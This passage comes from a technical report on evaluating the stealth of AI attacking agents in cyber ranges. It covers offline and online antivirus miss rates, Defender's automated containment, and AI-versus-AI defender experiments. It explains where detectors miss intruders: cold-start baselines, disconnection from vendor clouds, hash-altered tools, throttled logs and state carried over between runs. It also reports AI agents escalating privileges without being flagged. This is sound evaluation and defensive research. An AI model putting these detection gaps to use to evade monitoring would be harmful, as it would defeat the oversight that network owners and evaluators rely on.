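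Companies face this risk when they install a detector after a break-in has begun. In a new range, it can arise in every run, because the history and the attack start together. If an AI agent steals an administrator's account that no simulated user ever uses and logs on to one server 30 times, that server's score falls to 1.4 bits. The clerk's usual machine scored 1.1 after 600 logons, so the intruder's behaviour would appear almost as normal as hers.

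In a lab connected to the vendor's servers, a detector's baseline can carry over from one run to the next. Evaluators may reset the machines from a snapshot while the vendor's servers keep the records of earlier runs. If the machines and accounts return under the same names, the detector may treat them as the ones it has already observed. An attacker that takes the same route to a target server each time would then raise an alert for that target in the first two runs but not in the third. The model would appear stealthier, although only the baseline had changed.

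This contamination matters less within a single run if the detector has already learned from a month of clean activity. A 15-hour attack makes up about 2% of a 30-day history, and a detector that judges individual logons can alert on the attacker's first logon. Evaluators can reduce carry-over between runs by giving each run its own vendor account, but the detector then has a cold start in each new account.

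### Users who are too regular

Simulated users can also make an attacker too easy to find. Suppose a script logs the clerk on to the same machine 600 times and never to any other. Her machine then scores 0.1 bits, and each of the other 49 scores 9.3. Any logon to a different machine must come from an intruder, whereas a real clerk might cover for a colleague or borrow a computer in a meeting room.

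An intruder's logon would stand out less in a real office. If 200 employees each logged on 20 times a day, and 1% of those logons went to a machine the person hadn't used before, the detector would raise 40 false alerts a day, and the intruder's logon would add one more. In the scripted range, it would be the only alert. Measured stealth would then be too low, whereas a cold start usually makes it too high.

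Regular timing can also cause false alarms. One of Sentinel's detectors looks for repeated connections to untrusted public addresses at regular intervals, because malware often contacts its controller that way. A script that opens the same outside web page every five minutes produces a similar pattern, so an attacker's regular connections might be harder to distinguish from the script's.

Adding random variation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the script chose evenly among all 50 machines, the clerk would log on to each of them 12 times in 600 logons. Every machine would then score 5.6 bits, the same as before the detector had seen any logons. Real people have habits and break them for reasons, such as a new project or a broken laptop. Scripts have to reproduce both the habits and the exceptions for a detector to learn something useful from them.

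Realistic behaviour can also interfere with an experiment. Nyberg and colleagues at first let the scripts that simulated staff turn computers on, as real staff can. The scripts kept restarting machines that the defending agent had shut down to stop the attack, so the researchers removed that ability.

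## Tests of the same products with and without a connection

AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, has antivirus products scan the same malware with and without an internet connection. The difference in detection shows how much a product's file detection depends on its vendor's servers. These tests use files on single computers, so they measure only part of the detection lost in an isolated range, but they quantify losses that vendors describe only in words.

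### The March 2026 malware test

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) compares 20 consumer products, including Microsoft Defender Antivirus, on up-to-date Windows 11 computers. The testers assembled 10,000 malicious files. They looked for recent files that were reaching many users, and grouped variants so that no single piece of malware dominated the set. They stopped collecting at the beginning of February and tested the products at the beginning of March, with default settings and the latest updates.

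Each product first scanned the files without running them. The testers used on-access scans, which start when something opens or copies a file, and on-demand scans, which the user starts. They did both kinds offline and online. They then ran every file that no scan had detected, on computers that always had access to the cloud. A product failed if it didn't prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time.

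The products detected an average of 91.2% of the files offline and 96.8% online. Defender's rate rose from 89.2% offline to 98.1% online, and Panda's from 56.1% to 88.2%. ESET's barely changed, from 96.4% to 96.7%. Five products had the same rate either way. Four of them (Bitdefender, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE) use Bitdefender's engine and the fifth is K7, so they are closer to two independent examples than to five.

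### Counting the misses

Defender missed 10.8% of the files offline and 1.9% online. Its detection rate was only nine points lower offline, but an evaluator who measures stealth counts what the defences miss, and Defender missed about 5.7 times as many files. If an attacker's tools resembled the files in this test, cutting the connection would increase the number that passed Defender's scans by the same factor.

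The effect grows when an attack needs several files. If an attacker has to get two tools past the scanner and the results are independent, both would pass 0.04% of the time online and 1.2% of the time offline, about 32 times as often. Real tools by the same author are probably more likely to pass or fail together, so the true ratio would be smaller.

The table converts AV-Comparatives' detection rates into misses for all 20 products.

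| Product | Missed offline | Missed online | Offline misses per online miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 13.9% | 0.8% | 17.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.8% | 1.9% | 5.7 |
| Sophos | 14.5% | 3.2% | 4.5 |
| Malwarebytes | 7.6% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Panda | 43.9% | 11.8% | 3.7 |
| Kaspersky | 7.9% | 2.2% | 3.6 |
| Avast, AVG, Norton | 3.7% | 1.3% | 2.8 |
| Quick Heal | 29.6% | 11.7% | 2.5 |
| Trend Micro | 14.4% | 6.6% | 2.2 |
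| F-Secure, Fortect, TotalAV | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.6 |
| ESET | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| K7 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| Bitdefender, G Data, Total Defense, VIPRE | 2.2% to 2.8% | 2.2% to 2.8% | 1.0 |
| Average of all 20 | 8.8% | 3.2% | 2.8 |

McAfee had the highest detection rate online but only the sixteenth highest offline. Two evaluators could therefore isolate their ranges in the same way and introduce very different errors if they installed different products. A product whose detection rate doesn't fall offline isn't necessarily the better defence. K7's rate didn't fall, but with a connection K7 missed more than twice as many files as Defender.

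Defender's result is fairly stable. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025), from the previous September, Defender detected 88.4% of files offline and 97.9% online, so it missed about 5.5 times as many without a connection as with one. Panda's offline rate in that round was 67.6%, well above its March figure, although the testers used a different Panda product each time. The average for all products was also higher in September, at 93.1% offline and 98.0% online. Part of that difference may be because AV-Comparatives has, since 2026, removed some files that every product detected, which slightly lowers all the rates.

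Older results are a poor guide to current products. In 2022, Defender detected only 60.3% of files offline, compared with 98.8% online, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft Defender has one key weakness its rivals don’t*. It missed about 33 times as many files offline. Using the 60% figure today greatly overstates how much Defender's scans lose without a connection.

### Fresh updates and familiar files

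The offline computers in these tests were more up to date than those in many isolated ranges. They had received the latest updates just before the testers cut the connection, whereas a sealed snapshot may have detection content that is months old. The newest files in the March set were also about a month old by the time of the test. In that time, a vendor could have analysed a file in its cloud and sent computers an ordinary signature that works offline.

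Vendors get no such month when an AI agent writes its own tool. The gap could then be wider than 5.7 times, because the offline scan would have only general rules and local models, or narrower, because the vendor's reputation data wouldn't cover the tool either. AV-Comparatives chose files that were common among users, which are the kind an AI attacker is least likely to depend on.

### What happens when the malware runs

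The products stopped many of the files their scans had missed when the testers ran them. Defender missed about 190 of the 10,000 files in the online scans, but only seven of those compromised the computer. Panda missed about 1,180, of which 83 compromised it. Average protection across all 20 products after this stage was 99.79%. Products can recognise malware by what it does when it runs, so a scan alone understates what they can stop.

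The testers ran these files only with the cloud available, so they have no figure for offline behaviour detection, which an evaluator with an isolated range would want. Defender missed about 1,080 files in the offline scans. About 40 of those would have compromised the computer if behaviour detection had stopped the same proportion as it appears to have stopped online, and all of them would have if it had stopped none. The true number is probably much closer to 40, because Defender's local behaviour rules keep working without a connection.

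Even the online figure doesn't directly measure stealth, because AV-Comparatives records whether a product kept the computer safe, and an attack that succeeds may still raise an alert.

### When a disconnected scanner is stricter

Isolation can also work against the attacker. AV-Comparatives notes that a few products may detect certain files in an offline on-demand scan but miss them online, even when the files are run. It suggests that the local scanner uses more aggressive heuristics (looser rules for what counts as suspicious) when it can't reach the cloud.

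These products may also raise more false alarms offline. With a connection, a product can check a suspicious file against the vendor's list of known legitimate programs and let it through if it's listed. Offline, it can't make that check. AV-Comparatives gives one false-alarm total per product, from two for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, and doesn't separate offline scans from online ones, so the test doesn't show how large the effect is.

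A stricter scanner in a range could make an attacker's measured stealth too low. The evaluator may not notice that the scanner is prone to false alarms, because a network without users contains few legitimate programs for it to flag. A company with hundreds of employees might loosen the same settings within a week. AV-Comparatives says it would help if vendors disclosed which detections occur only in offline scans.

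### Two products that stopped every attack offline

AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026) describes a January test of security products on Windows 10 computers that had no internet connection at any point. The test is for factories, power plants and similar sites, which often keep their machines offline on purpose. Two products passed by stopping all five attacks, which seems to contradict the March results.

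The testers assumed that an attacker had access to the computer and had brought the malicious files on a USB drive. In the first three attacks, a custom program imitated the identifying details of a legitimate application. The first version had only those details, the second also had an invalid signing certificate, and the third had a leaked but valid one. The fourth attack used DLL sideloading, in which a trusted program loads a malicious library. In the fifth, the testers modified a legitimate application so that it also ran their code. A product had to block all five attacks at execution and still allow a legitimate update from a USB drive.

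AV-Comparatives published a report on each of the two products, both titled *Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026* (2026). The testers ran one of the products, Kaspersky Industrial CyberSecurity for Nodes, with Kaspersky's cloud reputation network turned off. Heuristic analysis and a feature called Applications Launch Control did most of the blocking.

Launch control checks whether a program has permission to run, whereas most of the detection in a consumer antivirus looks for signs that a file is malicious. The cloud helps with detection because the vendor has seen many more files than any one computer. In the Kaspersky test, the product generated a list of rules for allowed programs, ran for a time in a mode that only reported what it would block, and then began blocking. The list is on the computer, so checking it needs no connection. The product can stop a new attack tool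 that no vendor has seen, because the tool isn't on the list.

Trellix Endpoint Security, the other certified product, relied mainly on its Adaptive Threat Protection module. According to AV-Comparatives' report on Trellix, the configuration turned on offline scanning, set the machine-learning scanner to high and included a rule against creating new program files. Both products therefore had much stricter settings than the defaults in the March test. Such settings are practical on an industrial computer, which may run the same few programs for years, but on an office network they would hinder people who install software or write scripts.

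The certification shows that an offline computer can resist new malicious programs when its owner accepts tight limits on what may run. It is much weaker evidence about offline security products in general, because each vendor chose its own settings in advance and AV-Comparatives publishes reports only on products that pass. AV-Comparatives doesn't say in its announcement how many applicants failed, so the two that passed could be most of the applicants or a small fraction of them.

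AV-Comparatives runs a related certification, called Zero-Trust, on Windows 11 computers with cloud access. No product submitted in 2026 passed. This doesn't show that a connection makes protection worse, because the two certifications use different versions of Windows and each vendor chooses which one to enter.

The offline test also leaves out most of a network attack, including movement between computers and communication with an attacker's server. An AI agent that logs on with a stolen password and uses programs already on the computer might never try to run anything that launch control would block. Detecting that agent depends more on activity records and knowledge of what is normal, which this test doesn't cover.

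### Known espionage tools and altered copies

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a group or campaign that breaks into chosen targets and tries to stay hidden there for a long time. AV-Comparatives' *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (2026) examines whether consumer products recognise the tools these groups have used. In a press release on the study, AV-Comparatives (2026) says it tested 14 products on 7,579 files from 126 publicly documented groups, between November 2024 and February 2026.

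The testers scanned the files offline and online, repeated the tests after vendors had updated their products, and ran the files to see whether behaviour detection would catch them. At that last stage, every product detected more than 99% of the original files. The summary gives no average for the offline scans.

In Minimalist's forum thread *AV-Comparatives APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (2026), where readers who had seen the full report discussed it, one participant describes the execution results as online detection rates. If that is right, this study, like the March test, has no figure for behaviour detection on a disconnected computer.

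The result most relevant to AI attackers is that some products detected fewer files after the testers made small changes that gave each file a new hash without affecting what it did. One forum participant quotes detection rates on execution of 89.8% for Quick Heal and 93.3% for Trend Micro. These appear to be for the altered files, since every product scored above 99% on the originals. The figures are second-hand, but if they are correct, the changes raised Quick Heal's miss rate from less than 1% to about 10%.

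An AI agent can make such changes quickly and repeatedly. Lookups that search only for the old hash will miss the altered file, whether the list is on the computer or at the vendor, so a connection helps only through checks that examine the file's contents or behaviour. The gap that AV-Comparatives measured with common, unaltered files could therefore be quite different for an attacker who rebuilds each tool before using it.

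According to the forum discussion, the testers also took the unusual step of sending vendors the files their products had missed, and they tested the original files again later. The retests help measure delayed detection, which is whether a vendor adds protection after learning of a file. However, many of the tools were old and already public, and the testers didn't exclude old files, so the results are little evidence of how well the products would protect the first victim of a new tool.

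### Repeating a test against a changing service

*AV-Comparatives: APT Detection Coverage 2026* (2026), an entry on the website of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, lists the 14 vendors in the APT study. Any of them that use cloud detection can change it on their own servers at any time, and a tester can't restore an earlier version from a snapshot, as they could with a sealed computer.

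The test itself can cause such a change. If a product uploads a file during the first scan, the vendor may analyse it and recognise it in the second, as Microsoft did with Bad Rabbit. Similarly, if an evaluator runs an AI agent ten times in a connected lab, a tool could go unnoticed in the first run and raise an alert in the fifth. The agent would seem to have become less stealthy only because the vendor had learned to recognise the tool.

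AV-Comparatives tested all the products at about the same time in its March test, which makes the comparison between them fairer. It also checks that each vendor's cloud services are reachable. An offline scan is easier to repeat than an online test because the product and its detection content stay fixed, but its conditions are less like those on an ordinary company's network.

### Business products and longer attacks

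Companies buy different products from those in the March test, often ones with EDR and vendor analytics. In *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), AV-Comparatives tested 16 business products, including those from Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Elastic, against 1,000 recent malware samples. Elastic scored 100%, and Avast and Norton scored 99.8%. These headline figures don't separate offline from online detection, so they can't show how much detection any of the products would lose in an isolated range.

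Another series uses targeted attacks instead of large collections of files. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 (Enterprise)* (2025) consists of 15 attacks that the testers carried out by hand. They counted a computer as compromised when they had a stable command-and-control channel, which lets an attacker operate the computer remotely. The test measures protection, not detection, so a product that raised an alert but let the attacker keep the channel would presumably fail. An evaluator measuring stealth would count the same attack as detected.

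AV-Comparatives' Endpoint Prevention and Response test is closer to a full intrusion, because it accounts for how far an attack gets before a product detects and blocks it. Eleven of 14 products passed the 2026 round, according to the press release *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). The pass rate combines detection, blocking and response, so an evaluator can't tell from it how many steps went unnoticed.

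AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) is the test that most resembles a measurement of stealth. The testers ran a 14-step attack against business products set to detect without blocking, so the attack could continue after an alert. They also assessed how much noise the products produced. The announcement gives inconsistent counts, with seven products tested and nine certified, and it reports certifications instead of the number of steps each product detected.

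To measure how much detection an EDR product loses in isolation, testers would have to run the same long attack against it with and without a connection. A complete list of the steps it detected while connected would not be enough. An attack that lasts several days gives vendor analytics and baseline detection time to respond, which a scan of 10,000 files does not. AV-Comparatives' published comparisons cover only the file scan.

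## What commercial detection does in connected laboratories

Two recent exercises ran long attacks on networks whose commercial monitoring stayed online. They give some idea of what a vendor's servers contribute during an attack and how much that contribution can vary between runs. Neither exercise repeated the attack offline, so they can't show how much detection is lost in an isolated range.

### An automated attacker against Microsoft Defender

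The more detailed exercise comes from Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated penetration tester called NodeZero. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran NodeZero against seven Windows computers and one Linux computer on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft Defender XDR, which combines Defender's EDR with records from other Microsoft security products, monitored the network.

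The researchers wanted to compare AI models as defenders. In each round, a model read the results of the last attack and chose which Defender protections to turn on. The test software applied them and launched NodeZero again for one to two hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller security model from Cisco each went through four experiments of this kind. The researchers paired the experiments so that both models started from the same baseline attack, with none of the optional protections on. NodeZero attacked the network 20 times over nine days in May 2026.

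The lab was only partly connected. Prinos and Brush turned off cloud-delivered protection and sample submission, so Defender had no cloud lookups or detonation. They did this because Microsoft's detection intelligence changes on its own schedule, which would have introduced an uncontrolled variable. If Microsoft had learned to recognise one of NodeZero's tools between two rounds, the defending model might have received credit for the improvement. The EDR service stayed on, so the computers still sent their activity records to Microsoft and vendor analytics still worked.

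### Rules and automated containment

Defender stopped NodeZero's actions in two ways. The first was its attack surface reduction rules, which the operator (here the AI model) turns on. In six of the eight trials, the models settled on the same three protections: the rule against stealing passwords from LSASS, the rule against remote PsExec and WMI commands, and a Windows setting that also protects LSASS.

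The second was user containment. When Microsoft's service flags an account as being used by an intruder, the computers on the network block that account's remote logons, file access and remote commands, and can end its open sessions. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, only Microsoft's automated system can start a containment, though an administrator can undo one. Prinos and Brush left the automation at its default level.

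They counted the blocks from each source after the baseline attacks:

| Pair | Defending model | Blocks by operator's rules | Blocks by containment | Containment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude | 14 | 794 | 98.3% |
| 1 | Cisco | 12 | 607 | 98.1% |
| 2 | Claude | 5 | 762 | 99.3% |
| 2 | Cisco | 3 | 1,563 | 99.8% |
| 3 | Claude | 5 | 2 | 28.6% |
| 3 | Cisco | 6 | 17 | 73.9% |
| 4 | Claude | 6 | 36 | 85.7% |
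| 4 | Cisco | 0 | 926 | 100% |

Containment made up 98.9% of all 4,758 blocks. Its share in individual trials ranged from 28.6%, in a trial with only seven blocks, to 100%.

These shares probably overstate containment's importance. Defender logs every attempt that a contained account makes, so one containment decision can produce 500 blocks if the account tries to open 500 shared files. Defender reports the rules' blocks at most once an hour for each process. The count also doesn't appear to include files that the antivirus removed.

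The rules, however, covered password theft and remote commands, while containment stopped lateral movement, data collection and DCSync. Without containment, an evaluator would therefore lose detection at later stages of the attack, which the models' three chosen protections mostly didn't cover.

Containment was also selective. After the baseline attacks, Defender contained essentially one account, the one NodeZero used as its first foothold. It didn't contain the several other accounts NodeZero used, including administrators' accounts. Appel, a practitioner who demonstrated the feature in his own lab, broke in with a stolen administrator account and used it to create a backup account, and Defender contained both. His lab also ran Defender for Identity on its domain controller, and that product detected the new account when he added it to the administrators' group. The extra product may explain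 why containment reached further there.

### Does containment need the cloud?

Containment begins on Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's overview of the feature, the system links signals from computers, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident and works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls. It then sends a containment policy to every enrolled computer. Microsoft explained in October 2023 that each computer enforces this policy itself, so containment still works if the intruder has taken over the domain controllers.

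In the Horizon3.ai lab, containment blocked NodeZero thousands of times while cloud-delivered protection was off, so containment must rely on the EDR's own connection rather than on cloud lookups. Microsoft says a computer stores its records while that connection is down and uploads them later.

An isolated range would almost certainly lose containment, and with it nearly all the blocks in the table, because without a connection Microsoft receives no records to base a decision on and cannot deliver the policy. None of these sources describes a test of containment in an isolated range, however. The operator's two rules should still work, but their events would stay in each computer's own log.

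A computer that received a containment policy before going offline may keep enforcing that policy. Microsoft says containment ends within five days, whereas Appel gives a limit of 12 hours, perhaps because Microsoft has since changed the limit. If evaluators sealed a range and took a snapshot while a policy was active, every run from that snapshot might start with one account already blocked.

Containment can be fast enough to affect a short test. Microsoft describes an attack on an engineering company in June 2023 in which intruders tried to encrypt files about half an hour after their activity began. By then, Defender had identified the account they were using as compromised, and protected the enrolled computers. Microsoft chose this case to promote the feature, so the case doesn't show how often containment happens in time.

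In another of Microsoft's cases, Defender relied partly on the network's history. In August 2023, intruders reset the password of an administrator account at a medical research lab and began scanning the network with it. Enrolled computers had recorded no activity from that account for months. Defender contained the account based on signals from one server and the account's anomalous activity. In a new range, this kind of evidence would be weaker and containment might come later. Containment could still happen, because the Horizon3.ai lab triggered it repeatedly within nine days.

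### Two baseline runs, 111 and 991 events

Prinos and Brush report that a baseline attack on 18 May produced 111 containment events and another on 20 May produced 991, in the same lab with the same Defender configuration. They conclude that the vendor's automated layer changed during the study, without any action by the researchers or the models.

The product may have changed. Microsoft says it continuously evaluates the detectors behind containment and introduces new ones gradually, so a customer has no fixed version to test against. But the evidence for a change is weaker than a ninefold rise makes it seem.

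Prinos and Brush point out that new types of containment event appeared between the two dates, including blocked remote procedure calls (requests from one computer for another to run a function) and interrupted remote desktop sessions. But Microsoft had already described both controls in 2023, and Appel recorded remote desktop disconnections in his lab. Microsoft also says the controls it uses vary with the type and stage of the attack. The new events may have appeared because NodeZero took a different route, since its path varies between runs. A much larger attack is a less likely explanation, because the number of matched attack and defence events differed by only 21% between the two baselines.

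State carried over from earlier runs is another explanation. In early trials, alerts from previous runs accumulated until Microsoft's service rated the lab's computers as high risk. Defender then isolated machines, contained accounts and stopped NodeZero's later attacks almost immediately, so several consecutive runs produced hardly any results. This account is easier to believe because it is unflattering to NodeZero and comes from a company that sells it.

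A computer's risk level depends partly on its active alerts, and resolving them can lower it, according to Microsoft's device inventory guide. Microsoft can also add new alerts to an existing incident when they are closely enough related within a certain time. Its correlation engine looks for shared users, devices and files, among other things. If evaluators rebuilt a range with the same account and computer names, the first alert in Wednesday's run could therefore join Monday's incident, which already contains enough evidence for Defender to act.

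The containment could also have carried over from one baseline attack to the next. The two attacks were two days apart, and a containment can last up to five days. If Defender had contained NodeZero's first account during or after the earlier attack and nobody had released it, the later attack would have met blocks from the start. NodeZero would then have generated hundreds of events even if Microsoft had not changed how it detects attacks.

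After the second pair of experiments, Prinos and Brush began a full clean-up between runs, resolving old alerts, resetting the risk ratings and releasing isolated computers. The next two baselines had only 2 and 71 containment events, a drop they attribute to the clean-up. If they are right, leftover alerts strongly affected the earlier experiments and may account for much of the rise from 111 to 991.

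The results were still unstable after clean-up. In the fourth pair, the Cisco model chose only to leave the LSASS setting disabled, so Defender's configuration was effectively the same as in the baseline attack, yet containment events rose from 71 to 924. In the same pair, Claude turned on all three protections and the number fell to 34. One possible cause is that the researchers, who had to release contained accounts by hand in Microsoft's portal, missed one. Microsoft could also have changed a detector, or NodeZero could have used the contained account more.

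The direction of the change is also uncertain. The study's results table lists the 991 events under the first pair and the 111 under the second, so containment fell between the two baselines if the pairs ran in order. In either order, two runs with nominally the same settings produced very different numbers, and the study can't separate the possible causes.

This makes the order of runs important when testing AI attackers. Suppose evaluators run one model on Monday and another on Wednesday, using the same Microsoft account. If Monday's alerts are still active, Defender may contain the second model's account within minutes. The second model would then seem less stealthy than the first, even if both behaved identically.

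Carried-over state can also make a model look stealthier. If Wednesday's alerts join Monday's incident, an evaluator who counts only new incidents will find none for the second model, even though Microsoft's records contain its alerts.

### How throttling distorts detection times

Evaluators often want to know how long an attacker operated before the defences reacted, but Defender's records can make this hard to measure. Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity* explains that the hunting tool analysts use to search raw events shows each process at most once an hour for these rules. The event shows the time of the first occurrence in that hour.

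Suppose a rule blocks a process at 10:05 and again at 10:50, but the hunting tool shows only the 10:05 event. An evaluator looking for a reaction to the second attempt finds nothing near 10:50 and may record the attempt as undetected. If the evaluator matches it to the 10:05 event instead, the detection appears to come 45 minutes before the action. If the rule blocks 20 attempts in an hour, the tool still shows one event, and stealth measured per attempt is 95%, because 19 of the 20 attempts have no event of their own.

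The Horizon3.ai results have this problem. The PsExec and WMI rule produced 47 events, compared with 66 matching NodeZero actions, and the LSASS rule produced 55 events, compared with 370 attempts to steal passwords. No event from either rule fell within 60 seconds of a matching action, and the median gaps were between 8 and 24 minutes.

Throttling explains only part of this. Many of the PsExec and WMI events came from processes that NodeZero had started, so that rule probably did catch the attacker, perhaps more often than the log shows. The LSASS events came mainly from ordinary Windows processes and Azure's management software, so that rule seems to have reacted to harmless activity while NodeZero tried to steal passwords. The apparent detection rate of 15% (55 of 370) may include no detections of the attacker.

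Containment events don't have the hourly limit, and their times are accurate to the second. A single average detection time across both kinds of event would therefore mix precise times with times that can be wrong by most of an hour.

Prinos and Brush also checked Defender's records against NodeZero's. NodeZero reported 15 actions in which it delivered a program to a computer but something prevented the program from running. Defender's hunting records had a matching block within five minutes for 13 of them and none for the other two. The sample is tiny, but it shows that an attacker-side log can reveal blocks missing from Defender's records.

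The study also reports that between 86% and 100% of events had some matching detection, which puts NodeZero's measured stealth at 14% or less. This is weak evidence of whether a security analyst would have noticed NodeZero, because the researchers collected about 207,000 alerts over the 20 attacks. If these were spread evenly over the attacks and the eight computers, each computer would have had 11 to 22 alerts a minute. Almost any action would then have an alert around the same time, whether or not the action caused it.

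The study comes from one company, which tested one attacker against one security product on one small network. Its detection rates may not apply to CrowdStrike, or to an AI model that moves through a network differently. The finding that the vendor's servers keep information between runs is the most likely to apply elsewhere, because any product that correlates alerts over several days has to keep information for that long.

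### The AI Security Institute's staging environment

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the second exercise, a two-week search for weaknesses in the institute's own staging environment. That environment is a copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on AWS.

The attacking agent started with the access of an ordinary researcher on one virtual machine. Its goals were to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. The model worked autonomously in some tests, while in others a security researcher directed it and approved each action. Both approaches revealed a weakness in how the platform separated its users. Exploiting it took five steps, and one model found the whole route for less than £150 in usage costs.

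A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag anything the autonomous agents did. A more advanced monitor, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on its machines, identified some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous. It flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials (take on the permissions of another account or role) and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

The same activity would therefore have given two different stealth figures. Every autonomous run would have counted as undetected with only the basic system installed, but the advanced monitor would have detected at least one. An evaluator who reports that an AI agent went undetected has to name the detection product used, even when the network has full access to its vendors.

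The exercise can't support a more precise claim because AISI doesn't report how many runs or alerts there were, or name either product. It also doesn't say whether the flagged actions belonged to the successful five-step route or to failed attempts elsewhere. If they came only from failed attempts, an agent that went straight to the right weakness might have avoided detection by both products.

The result also doesn't show that the models were incapable of hiding. The goals AISI lists don't include avoiding detection, so an agent had no evident reason to stop after a few failed attempts to assume credentials. The quiet staging environment may also have helped the monitor by making strange traffic easier to notice.

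## What studies of AI attackers record about detection

Most studies of AI attackers measure how far an attack gets. To support a claim about stealth, researchers also have to establish which detection products were running, whether those products could connect to their vendors' servers, how much activity the products had observed before the attack, how long the observation lasted, and whether an alert counted as detection. The published studies provide only some of this information.

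### Ranges with nothing to evade

In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid getting caught by a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check. AISI couldn't check this when it tested Claude Mythos Preview fourteen months later, because the range it used, The Last Ones, had no defences. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but nothing could have detected any of them, so the lack of detections can't be counted as perfect stealth and the test provides no measure of stealth.

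AISI concludes only that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it has access to the network.

Installing EDR alone wouldn't have made the test a measure of stealth, because AISI didn't penalise the model for setting off alerts. If a run with EDR had raised 20 alerts, they would show how noisy the model is by default, but not how well it could avoid detection if asked to.

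AISI expects that ranges without defences will stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It planned endpoint detection, active monitoring and real-time incident response for later ranges, but Zero Energy still had nobody to respond to alerts.

### What an AI defender noticed

Some researchers use a second AI model as the defender and measure how long it takes to detect the attacker. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 such experiments in *Synthetic APTs*. In each one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker and imitated one of five hacking groups linked to governments, using a prompt based on public descriptions of the group's methods.

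Ten experiments used an imitation company network of about 20 machines. The other ten used a military exercise with about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency. On each network, the defender was Opus 4.6 in half of the experiments and alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work, in the other half.

The defending model started 30 minutes before the attacker. It could read alerts from Wazuh, inspect machines remotely with Velociraptor and search stored logs in Elasticsearch. The networks had no connection to the public internet. This has little effect on these tools, because they run on the range's own servers. However, they don't include the cloud classifiers and vendor analytics of a commercial EDR product, so these would have been missing even with a connection.

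Balassone and colleagues defined stealth as the time between the attacker's first observable action and the defending model's first detection, which could be an alert, a log entry or a response. They report times for 13 experiments, from 8 minutes to about two hours, with a median of 30 minutes. Their results table lists four other experiments as never detected, but they count only three in the text. The table lists three more as not applicable, because of a crashed console, a defender whose session ended early and a stalemate.

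Measured stealth therefore depends on how a reader counts:

- 15% (3 of 20), using the number in the text;
- 20% (4 of 20), using the table;
- 24% (4 of 17), leaving out the three experiments without a result;
- 35% (7 of 20), treating those three as undetected.

An undetected run can also reflect a poor defender rather than a stealthy attacker. In one experiment on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords, and the defending model, alias2-mini, never detected it. Wazuh had raised alerts for repeated failed logins in other experiments, so the evidence was probably available to the defender. Opus 4.6 missed the attacker in one of its ten experiments as defender and alias2-mini in three, although both faced the same attacking model, imitating the same groups on the same networks.

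Which hacking group the attacker imitated had no clear effect on detection. Balassone and colleagues describe APT29, a Russian intelligence group, as "ultra-stealthy", but the defending models noticed the attacker imitating it in all four experiments, within 16 minutes to two hours. Two of the four undetected runs imitated Lazarus, a North Korean group better known for theft and destructive attacks than for stealth. Each combination was run only once, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

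Some of the quietest activity depended on passwords that came with the range. In eight of the ten company-network experiments, the attacker used them to take control of Velociraptor and then ran commands through it. In network traffic alone, those commands looked like ordinary administration. In one case, the attacker took over the whole Windows network within 84 minutes and the defending model detected nothing. A company that had changed those passwords would have closed this route. Even if it hadn't, an EDR product on each machine would probably have recorded the commands.

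Scanning and password guessing triggered most of the detections. Simple rules can catch both without a vendor's cloud or weeks of history. The attackers also didn't disguise their traffic, erase their traces or use custom malware. Isolation may therefore have had little effect on detection in these experiments. It would matter more with an attacker who avoided scanning and password guessing.

The detection times may also contain errors because an AI model drafted each experiment's timeline from the logs, although a person then checked it and corrected mistakes.

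### A fast detection that may be a false alarm

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that used the same two networks and monitoring tools, compared attacks with and without an AI defender. The monitoring software was present in both cases, but nobody read its alerts when there was no defender. The paper reports detection times only for the four runs with a defender.

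| Network | Defending model | First detection | Attacker shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | No |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | No |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes after detection |
| Military | alias2-mini | Never | No, but it took over no machines |

In the last of these runs, alias2-mini watched the internal network while the attacker worked on the outward-facing mail servers. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins stopped the attack, which shows that a run can end well for the defender without any detection.

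Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that alias2-mini detected the attacker about ten times faster than Opus 4.6 on the company network, but their own figures give a factor of six. The detection itself is also doubtful. It appears to consist of alias2-mini noticing connections from one part of the network and blocking them. In their list of defensive actions, they describe the effect as blocking connections from Wazuh's agents, the programs that send each machine's records to the monitoring server, so the model may have detected its own monitoring system.

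A defender that raises alarms at anything will score well on a measure based on the first detection. Nyberg and colleagues avoided this problem by first running their range without an attacker and counting the false alerts. A similar run here would have shown how soon alias2-mini reported an intruder when there was none.

These attackers were told to stay hidden by working slowly and blending in with normal traffic, but they scanned and guessed passwords in large volumes. On the military network, Wazuh raised 4,157 alerts before Opus 4.6 recognised the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a real intruder, and they leave open whether prompting alone can make a model evasive. Missing vendor detection makes an attacker look stealthier, but an attacker's failure to follow its stealth instructions makes the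 defences look better, and the study can't show which effect was larger.

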